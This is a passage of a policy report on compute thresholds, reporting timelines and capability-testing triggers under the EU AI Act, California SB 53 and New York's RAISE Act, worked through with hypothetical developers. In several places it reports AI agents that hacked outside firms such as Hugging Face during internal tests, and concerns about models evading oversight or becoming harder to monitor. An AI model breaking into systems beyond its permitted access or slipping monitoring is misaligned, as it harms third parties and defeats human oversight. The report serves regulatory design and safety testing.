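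GPT-4.5 was still a better model than GPT-4o, which scored 127. Whether it counts as an early trigger depends on the index score at which the regulated capability appears. If that score were 140, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would catch GPT-4.5, which lacks the capability, and miss o1, which has it. At 135, both models would have the capability, and the only error would be missing o1. At 145, neither would have it, and the only error would be catching GPT-4.5.

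There is also a reasonable case for catching a model like GPT-4.5. Its pretraining loss was lower than o1's, so a regulator who ignored it because of its first test scores could be surprised by its capabilities a few months later, after further training.

### Placing the cases

The table uses the American threshold and an illustrative pass mark of 140 on Anthropic's index. The index measures general ability, so it is only a proxy for a regulated capability. The entries show how well the threshold would sort these models, including those released before the laws took effect.

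| | Scores 140 or more | Scores below 140 |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^26 FLOP** | Caught correctly: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, by outside guesses | Early trigger: GPT-4.5, by outside estimates |
| **Below 10^26 FLOP** | Late trigger: some of the 2026 Claude models, by Anthropic's account; o1, by outside estimates | Left alone correctly: GPT-4o, by outside estimates |

The Claude models in the lower left cell are unnamed, but their placement is the most certain in the table for two reasons. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 149 by 2025, so any model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must be far above the pass mark. The statement about the Claude models' compute also comes from their developer.

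The entries in the top row are less certain. Nesov's first estimate for the Opus 4 models was about four times his revised one. If outsiders have overestimated GPT-4.5 by the same factor, it took only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold would correctly exclude it. The same error would reduce the guess for Fable 5 from 3 × 10^26 to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, making it another late trigger. The top row could then be empty. Underestimates are also possible, but they seem less likely for Anthropic's models because McCandlish also wrote that outsiders often overestimate the compute needed to train them, as 机器之心 reports.

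In a similar table about hacking, the two models that broke into Hugging Face would go in the left column because they found an unknown flaw and used it against a real company. We can't choose the row without knowing how much compute OpenAI used to train them.

A better table would use a test of hacking or biology instead of a general index, with every model tested under the same conditions and every compute total calculated the same way. Developers could supply those totals, but they have commercial reasons to keep them private, because the size of a training run reveals something about the model's size and cost.

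The public may also never learn of cases in which the law works, even if the threshold catches a dangerous model in time and the developer reports a problem. Under SB 53, California's public-records law does not cover incident reports to the emergency office or developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, could not tell at the August hearing whether any company was complying with the law.

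## When do reporting duties start, compared with when a capability arrives?

Lawmakers who regulate AI models by training compute must also decide when developers have to report information. The European Union requires notice when a developer plans a large enough training run. California and New York require most of their information when a developer releases a model or after something goes wrong. Regulators could therefore learn about the same model many months apart, and some only after it has gained a dangerous capability.

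### Two weeks' notice in Europe

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute, and notify the Commission if the total will reach the threshold after all.

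The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method, but it need not include test results. A developer can attach arguments that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using forecast benchmark scores if the model doesn't exist yet. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

Notice can come well before duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Under the guidelines, these duties apply once the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. But the guidelines also require risk assessment throughout a model's lifecycle, which they define as beginning at the start of pretraining. It is therefore somewhat unclear what a developer must do before its model reaches the threshold.

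The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update as of April. The July text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

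On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

### Which operations count

For a long time, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that published estimates usually covered only the final pretraining run. The EU and the American states both count more than that run, but the EU's rules are much more detailed.

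| Type of compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Updating the model counts; writing the attempts probably does too | Counts, without further detail |
| Distillation | Training the teacher doesn't count; running it probably does | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data | Generating it counts if the data are private, but not if they are public | Not mentioned |
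| Reward models | Training them doesn't count; the rule for running them is unclear | Not mentioned |
| Run-time compute after release | Doesn't count | Outside the definition, which covers only training |

Illinois defines a frontier model in nearly the same words as California and New York, so the right-hand column probably describes its law too.

Under the EU's guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They don't mention reinforcement learning by name, but a model in that stage trains on text it has written itself, which is a kind of private synthetic data. The developer counts the compute used to generate such data, even for samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Every pass over repeated data also counts. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model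 trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the calculation uses the full 10 trillion.

The exception for public data creates an odd incentive, because a developer could apparently lower its total by publishing the synthetic text it had trained on.

In the earlier distillation example, the EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher. If running the teacher and training the student both count, the student's total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. With the teacher's training included, the total would be almost six times the threshold.

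New York's RAISE Act originally also covered models distilled from a frontier model. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the 2026 amendment removed that rule and a condition that a model's compute cost more than $100 million.

### What the states require

| Event | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer plans a run above the threshold | Notice within two weeks | No notice | No notice of the run, but a large developer needs a company disclosure on file |
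| Staff use the model before release | Coverage is disputed | Large developers send summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same |
| The developer releases the model | Systemic-risk duties apply | Transparency report by the time of release | The same |
| A serious incident occurs | Report "without undue delay" | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours |

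A company becomes a "frontier developer" in California when it starts training a model for which it intends to use enough compute, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The law therefore counts planned compute, as the EU does. But this status does not require the company to tell the state about the run. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The first document about a particular model is the transparency report, which can appear on the day of release. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments in it, while smaller ones need only give basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

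The wording is less clear about a training run in progress. A developer can be a "frontier developer" if it only intends to use the compute, but a "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, and the partly trained model causes an incident at 6 × 10^25. A lawyer could argue that the model already counts because the developer has begun training a frontier model, or that it doesn't count yet because its training hasn't used enough compute.

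The law also requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. That could include a model upgraded through reinforcement learning, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

One duty in New York's law applies earlier. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the State Senate's text. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The responsible state office can ask for more, but the law doesn't require the statement to describe the model, its compute or its capabilities.

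Illinois law names development as a trigger, but its main disclosure duties begin at deployment, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three state laws, arguing that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### One model, four possible deadlines

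Suppose a company called Elm pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days. It then starts reinforcement learning, which adds 5 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The total reaches the European threshold on day 20 of this second stage:

9 × 10^24 + 20 × 5 × 10^22 = 10^25

By day 5, at 9.25 × 10^24 FLOP, the model could already pass the hacking test from the first section, though nobody has run the test. The table shows the latest date developers can give notice if they always have two weeks to do so.

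| What starts the two weeks | Notice due | Compared with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute; Elm planned 40 days of reinforcement learning from the start | 76 days before reinforcement learning begins | 81 days before |
| Planned compute; Elm planned 15 days, but on day 12 decides to continue to day 40 | Day 26 | 21 days after |
| Only compute already used | Day 34 | 29 days after |
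| A threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Never | Never |

The first two rows follow the European rule. In the first, Elm expects before pretraining that it will use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so it notifies the Commission nearly three months before the capability appears. In the second, the original plan totals only 9.75 × 10^24 FLOP, so Elm has nothing to report until it revises the plan. The second case may be common, because a developer has good reason to extend reinforcement learning when the model is still improving quickly.

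Elm would need 1,820 days of reinforcement learning, about five years, to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even then, the California and New York laws would not require it to report that it had crossed the threshold.

The date also depends on which compute Elm counts. In this kind of training, about a quarter of the compute goes to writing attempts and the rest goes to updating the model. If Elm counted only the updates, it would put the crossing at day 27 instead of day 20.

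The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. An estimate just below 10^25 FLOP could therefore be acceptable for a model whose true total was almost 1.3 × 10^25, a total Elm would reach only on day 80. The Commission expects developers to use their best judgement and record their assumptions, so Elm can't just choose the low end. But an honest error of the permitted size could still delay notice by two months.

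Outsiders can do little to catch such a mistake. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

### When the total stays below the threshold

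Counting planned compute solves Elm's problem if Elm plans honestly and far enough ahead. It doesn't help with a rival, Fir, that follows the same recipe but stops reinforcement learning on day 10, at a total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. By then Fir's model has had the capability for five days, but neither its planned nor its measured compute ever crosses the threshold. Requiring Fir to give notice would take a lower threshold, a broader way of counting compute, or a trigger other than compute.

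European law partly provides such a trigger. A model as capable as the most advanced ones counts as a systemic-risk model however little compute it used, and its developer must meet the corresponding duties. But the guidelines explain that, until the Commission adds other criteria, a developer must notify it only if a model meets the compute threshold or if the developer makes a large enough modification to a model that already has these capabilities. Fir could therefore have the full set of duties without having to tell anyone that its model exists. According to LexisNexis, the Commission had also given its work on systemic-risk criteria low priority in 2026.

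The Commission can designate Fir's model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In that case, the duties start when Fir learns of the decision. The Commission first has to find the model and judge its capabilities, so designation will usually come after the capability arrives, perhaps long after.

The Californian law has no such procedure. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendations.

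### Changing another company's model

A company can also bring out a capability by modifying someone else's model. The Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the European threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

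By the estimates given earlier, the reasoning training behind o1 and R1-Zero took much less than a third of the original model's training compute. Another company could have made either improvement to an existing model and stayed below the limit. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications met its criterion in 2025, and expects the criterion to matter more as developers use more compute for modifications. The criterion is only indicative of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still act on a modification that used little compute but had a large effect.

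Under the indicative rules, a model's total training compute can also exceed the European threshold without either company that trained it having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The first company doesn't have to notify because it stayed below the threshold, and the second doesn't because it used less than a third of the original compute.

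If the first company kept its compute figure secret, the second might face a much stricter limit. For a model without systemic risk, the fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the limit that would apply if the second company knew that figure.

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a separate covered model, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. California's current law has no separate threshold for companies that modify existing models. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use," which suggests that a company making small changes to another developer's frontier model would not count as a frontier developer.

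### Use before release

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model can be dangerous during that time. The EU AI Act is least clear about this period. Its duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu calls this a structural gap because lawmakers had finished products in mind, while the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during internal tests.

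The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company whose unreleased model runs part of its customer service would probably meet this condition, but one whose model only runs research experiments probably would not.

The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over cases in which their agents hacked other firms, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

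The state laws address internal use more directly. California and New York require a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. It must then send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless it has set or agreed to another reasonable schedule.

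These duties could reveal a capability before release, but with a delay. If a developer sends a summary and discovers the next day that an unreleased model can break into computers, the state may not hear about it for nearly three months. The duties also apply only to large developers' models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Elm's model is too small, so neither state would receive a summary, however widely Elm's staff used it.

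### What incident reports reveal

An incident report can show that a model had a capability by a certain date, but not when the capability arrived. Suppose Elm's model were large enough for the state laws to cover it, and it broke into a hospital's computers on day 60, patients were hurt, and Elm discovered the cause on day 70. Elm would have to report the incident by day 73 in New York and day 85 in California, which is 68 and 80 days after the capability arrived on day 5. If there were still an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states would require Elm to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that risk. Elm would file no report if the model never caused an incident or nobody traced one to it.

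New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day period starts when the incident is discovered. Neither deadline applies if the event falls outside the legal definition of an incident, as California judged the Hugging Face breach did.

It is also unclear which incidents the EU requires developers to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with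 the company. According to Euractiv, the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a developer must report it.

The Commission can question developers without waiting for a report. According to Uuk, it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An answer to that question could reveal a risk before it causes harm, but the Commission has to know which developers to ask.

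California officials still have to decide how to sort the incident reports they receive. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list this among the early choices that will shape the law for years. They also think the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The public will see only anonymised totals, in yearly reports starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

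## When should tests for dangerous capabilities be run?

A developer can report a dangerous capability only if it knows the capability exists, and it usually has to run a test to find out unless the capability has already caused harm. An evaluation trigger is the event or measurement that requires a developer to run such a test. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using measured capabilities to decide whether a developer needs more safeguards before a risky step, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. The developer therefore has to test early enough to have the results before taking that step.

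### What can set off a test

| Trigger | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compute reaches a multiple of the last tested model's | The developer can schedule tests before the run | Better methods raise ability with little extra compute |
| A fixed time passes | It covers gradual gains from fine-tuning and tools | Progress speeds up between tests |
| Training reaches a stage, such as the end of pretraining | Results arrive before the next stage begins | Ability rises a lot within one long stage |
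| The model gets new tools or wider access | It covers changes that involve no training | Outsiders add tools without telling the developer |
| A cheaper early test gives a high score | It responds to ability itself | The cheap test measures the wrong skill |
| The developer is about to release the model | The model is almost in its final form | Staff may have used it for months already |

### From multiples to deadlines

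In 2023, the research group METR proposed written safety policies for leading AI developers. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies. The early policies relied heavily on the first trigger in the table.

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. In its draft that December, OpenAI promised to test its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs," as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger, which is consistent with the Chinchilla rule that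 model size grows as the square root of compute.

All three companies chose effective compute over raw FLOP, so they already knew that better methods could make a raw count misleading. They have since moved toward other triggers.

Anthropic's fourfold rule seems to have lasted until the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains no compute multiple. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, this analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

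These are deadlines for publishing an analysis, and the 30 days start when the company makes its own judgement. If nobody tests an internal model until two months after it gains a capability, the deadline also falls two months later.

The policy's changelog gives no specific reason for dropping the fourfold rule. It does explain that Anthropic had earlier removed a required sixfold safety buffer, in October 2024, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure and research kept making specific methods out of date. The consequences of a test have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic promised under the first policy to pause development if it could not put the right protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy promises a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable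 models, so less depends on the exact date of a test.

In February 2026, Anthropic also described a simpler trigger, promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The company made this promise because it had become hard to rule out that its models could automate AI research, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. A developer can apply a rule like this without first determining whether the model is dangerous.

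According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, better reasoning lets the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore turned to automated tests that staff can run more frequently. A testing rule based on doublings of compute during training runs would not cover improvements made outside those runs.

Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold figure in a February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework and promised to test regularly, and more often if progress outpaced the safety buffer. Version 3.1, from 2026, adds "Tracked Capability Levels", according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Reaching one triggers an assessment before the model gets to a more dangerous "Critical Capability Level", so the result of one test determines when a closer assessment is due.

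### The EU's trigger points

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers largely choose what triggers a test. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of systemic-risk models to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life, at trigger points that each developer defines and justifies. The Code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, run-time compute or "affordances" (the tools and permissions a model has).

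A developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market. It must repeat the relevant parts if a later change, such as more post-training or new tools, undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, it must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code's list is broad enough to cover a model like Fir's, which gained a hacking capability while staying below the European compute threshold. But the Code applies only to models that the developer already treats as posing systemic risk. It also sets no number for any trigger point, so one signatory could test at every doubling of compute while another tests only at the end of each training stage.

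### One model, two measures of growth

Suppose a company called Hazel pretrains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and tests it. Hazel then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% of the pretraining compute, on reinforcement learning. This gives a compute-equivalent gain of five, meaning Hazel would have needed 10^26 FLOP to reach the same scores through pretraining alone.

| | Raw FLOP | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
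| At the first test | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Rise | 1.1-fold | Fivefold |
| Twofold trigger | No test | Test |
| Fourfold trigger | No test | Test |
| Sixfold trigger | No test | No test |

With a fourfold trigger, Hazel has to test the model again if it counts effective compute but not if it counts raw FLOP. On the raw count, it could do 30 times as much reinforcement learning before a test was due. The sixfold trigger doesn't require a test on either count, so a developer using it would have to rely on a time limit to catch the improvement.

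Hazel can't know that the gain is fivefold until it has tested the model after reinforcement learning, so it can't use that figure to decide whether a test is due. Hazel could forecast the gain, but Epoch AI's estimates of the gain from reasoning methods ranged from 1 to 100. If Hazel forecast a threefold gain, it would wrongly conclude that no test was due.

The way a developer calculates effective compute can also hide the gain. Google DeepMind defined it as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. If Hazel used a scaling law for pretraining loss, it would get 2 × 10^25 both times, because that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The fourfold trigger would not be reached despite the improvement. This may be why Google DeepMind had a separate time limit for fine-tuning.

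Hazel can use a small test to decide when to run a full round of testing. During pretraining, it can track the loss, which Kaplan says can forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends. During reinforcement learning, it can give saved copies of the model a short set of automated tasks. If the model has 200 billion parameters and makes ten attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks, using 100,000 tokens per attempt, the test takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the compute Hazel used for reinforcement learning, so it could run the test every day. A sudden rise in the score would trigger the full round.

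Cheap tests work best for skills that a program can grade, and they stop being useful once most models pass them. The newest models can be hard to measure even with expensive tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How far below the danger level?

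An early-warning test has to flag a model before it becomes dangerous, because the model will keep improving until the next test. Google DeepMind wanted tests that a model would pass while it still needed at least six times as much effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, to reach a critical capability level.

The required margin follows from the worst case. Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous and W the level at which the test raises the alarm. Suppose a model is just below W at one test, so nothing happens. By the next test, its effective compute may have grown by a factor k. Someone may then add better prompts, fine-tuning or tools with a compute-equivalent gain of g, which brings the total to W × k × g. To keep this at or below D, the alarm level must satisfy

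W ≤ D/(k × g)

If tests run at every fourfold rise in compute, and later improvements add the equivalent of another threefold rise, the alarm threshold must be set at one-twelfth of the dangerous level. If later improvements could equal a tenfold rise, it must be set at one-fortieth. If safeguards take several months to prepare, the safety margin must also cover growth during that time.

Anthropic's first policy combined a fourfold test interval with a sixfold buffer, which left room for only a 1.5-fold later gain. The policy had testers use 1% of compute to draw out the model's abilities, so the tests were supposed to cover some of the later gains in advance. Google DeepMind likewise counted any ability that "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding could bring out. If testers already use the best available tools, g has to cover only future improvements.

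Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* suggests one way to estimate the difference that tools and prompts make. The researchers made two forecasts of how AI agents would do on tests of programming, hacking and AI research, one assuming little work on prompts, tools and scaffolding and the other assuming much more. They call the first forecast conservative, which is reasonable for predicting progress, but the second is the cautious choice for setting a safety margin.

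#### Time limits and faster progress

A time limit is simpler to apply than a compute multiple, but the margin it needs depends on how fast progress is. A footnote in Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow ninefold every six months, or 81-fold in a year. The middle row below combines two estimates from earlier sections, a fourfold yearly rise in training compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency.

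| Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time for a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 24-fold | 2.2-fold | 4.9-fold | 5.2 months |
| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 3.8 months |

A sixfold buffer would cover six months of growth at the first two rates if nobody improved the model further with new tools, but it would be too small at the third rate.

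In October 2024, Anthropic extended its time limit between tests from three months to six. Epoch AI has since estimated that progress on its capability index sped up by 90% in April of that year. If that is right, six months at the new pace brought almost four times as much progress on the index as three months at the old one. Anthropic could hardly have known this at the time, and it kept its fourfold compute trigger as a second check. But the speedup is a good reason to review time limits whenever the pace of progress changes.

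#### Turning the margin into a test score

A developer also has to estimate what score a model would get at a twelfth or a fortieth of the danger level. All-or-nothing scores make this difficult because they can stay low until shortly before a capability appears. In the hacking test with 50 tasks of 20 steps each, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes only about six tasks with one attempt at each, and luck could easily make that three or nine.

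An alarm set at six completed tasks would therefore be unreliable. Testers could instead start the model at each of the 1,000 steps, with the earlier steps already done, and set the alarm at 90% of steps completed. Chance would then usually move the score by only a percentage point or two. But this wouldn't test whether the model can recover from its own mistakes.

Existing forecasting methods may not give enough warning for these margins. The fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues looked ahead by at most a 4.3-fold rise in training compute, less than a sixfold buffer and far less than a fortyfold one. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's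 *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

A larger margin brings more false alarms. At 24-fold growth a year, an alarm at a fortieth of the danger level would come about 14 months before the developer's models reached that level without further help. Stopping all work for that long would be very expensive. But an alarm can come early if the first response is closer testing, and Google DeepMind's first framework allowed the company to use more precise early-warning tests instead of halting development.

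*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a safety margin, to allow for errors in estimating the risk and the effect of safeguards. The EU Code calls for a margin that accounts for later improvements and for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability. Neither document sets a general size for the margin, and the right size probably differs between capabilities.

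### What frequent tests cost

Suppose a developer last tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and now plans a run of 10^26. If it tests each time compute doubles, it will test at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP and again at the end. If it tests each time compute quadruples, it will test only at 4 × 10^25 and at the end. Tests during the run may underestimate the finished model's capabilities because they usually come before the learning-rate cooldown.

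The computing cost of testing is modest. If each round used 1% of the training run's total compute to draw out the model's abilities, four rounds would add 4%. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, so four rounds would add $2.8 million.

Skilled staff are harder to find than compute. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. This was its main argument for testing every six months instead. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that one round of tests finished three days late because the team wanted more time to draw out the model's ability. It also reported that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

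Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models. Still, a frequent test that gives the model only one attempt could miss a capability that a slower, more careful test would find.

Some tests are too slow to repeat every few weeks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes simulations of whole attacks. To assess biological risk, for example, researchers might ask novices to carry out a core sequence of steps, some with access to the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. This measures the danger much more directly than written questions do, but researchers have to recruit people and supervise them through long experiments.

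The sensible compromise is to run automated tests often and save the more careful, expensive ones for when an automated result, a new tool or an important decision calls for them. The EU Code roughly does this. The biggest risk is in biology, where automated tests are least informative and careful ones take longest, so a developer may need a wider margin there than for hacking.

### Testing only before release

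Testing shortly before release has clear advantages because the model is almost finished, the developer knows which tools customers will get, and one thorough round can inform the release decision. But if this is the only test, the model may already have been dangerous for months, during which someone could have stolen it or staff could have given it access to important systems. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test of hacking skills, before one of the two models involved had been released. That breach is also a reason to start testing early, while the model is weaker, and to keep it securely contained.

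Some company policies now cover the period before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. For a model that reaches "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. OpenAI can apply this second rule in time only if it tests models during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, which allows such tests but sets no dates for them. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover some unreleased models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research and considers significantly riskier than the models in earlier reports.

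A model's abilities can also change after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retest it before adding a tool, and withdraw it if necessary. Once the company has published the model's parameters, it can't retest copies that other people have downloaded before they add tools, or withdraw those copies. A test before an open release therefore has to allow for any fine-tuning and tools that outsiders might add over the following years, which means a larger g and an earlier alarm.

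Outside evaluators could help in the period before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, one of which is that these evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. With enough access, they could notice an unexpected jump in a model's ability between scheduled tests and ask for a full round of tests. A regulator that relies on the developer's count of effective compute would have to wait for the developer to notice the jump.

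## What could replace or supplement a fixed compute line?

A regulator can move a fixed compute threshold, tie it to the largest training runs, or measure something else, such as a company's size or a model's test scores or pretraining loss. Each option would correct some cases where the rules apply too early or too late, but create others.

### Moving the number

Heim and Koessler want regulators to keep compute as a first filter and adjust the threshold as training methods change. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer written shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, describes how that could work. A regulator sets the threshold just above the compute of the best current models, and developers test every model that crosses it. A developer faces restrictions only if the tests find a danger. Otherwise, the regulator raises the threshold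 for the next generation.

Raising the threshold avoids triggering regulation too early, and it suits dangers that no model poses yet. But once a dangerous capability exists, the threshold would have to fall as fast as training becomes more efficient.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a regulator that starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to lower it to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. A run of that size costs about $320,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, and would cost about $120,000 after three years of cheaper chips. Many universities and start-ups could then afford to cross the threshold. The essay leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

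Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, questioned the use of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small recent models often beat larger, older ones because they have better data and post-training. A threshold that doesn't account for this will probably fail to reduce risk.

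Later evidence supports much of this, including the nearly equal exam scores of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Transformer replies that the alternatives are worse. A model's user numbers, spending and demonstrated impact track performance less closely than compute does, and regulators can measure some of them only after release. Testing every new model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that obviously pose no danger, which many start-ups could not afford.

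That reply deals with early triggers better than with late ones. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, a test can clear it, but a dangerous model below the threshold never gets tested. The essay suggests counting reinforcement learning and possibly run-time compute, or copying a clause from some versions of SB 1047 that also covered models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. That clause could have covered DeepSeek-V3, but a developer can't be sure before training whether it will cover their model. The essay accepts the clause despite calling it "a bit of a fudge".

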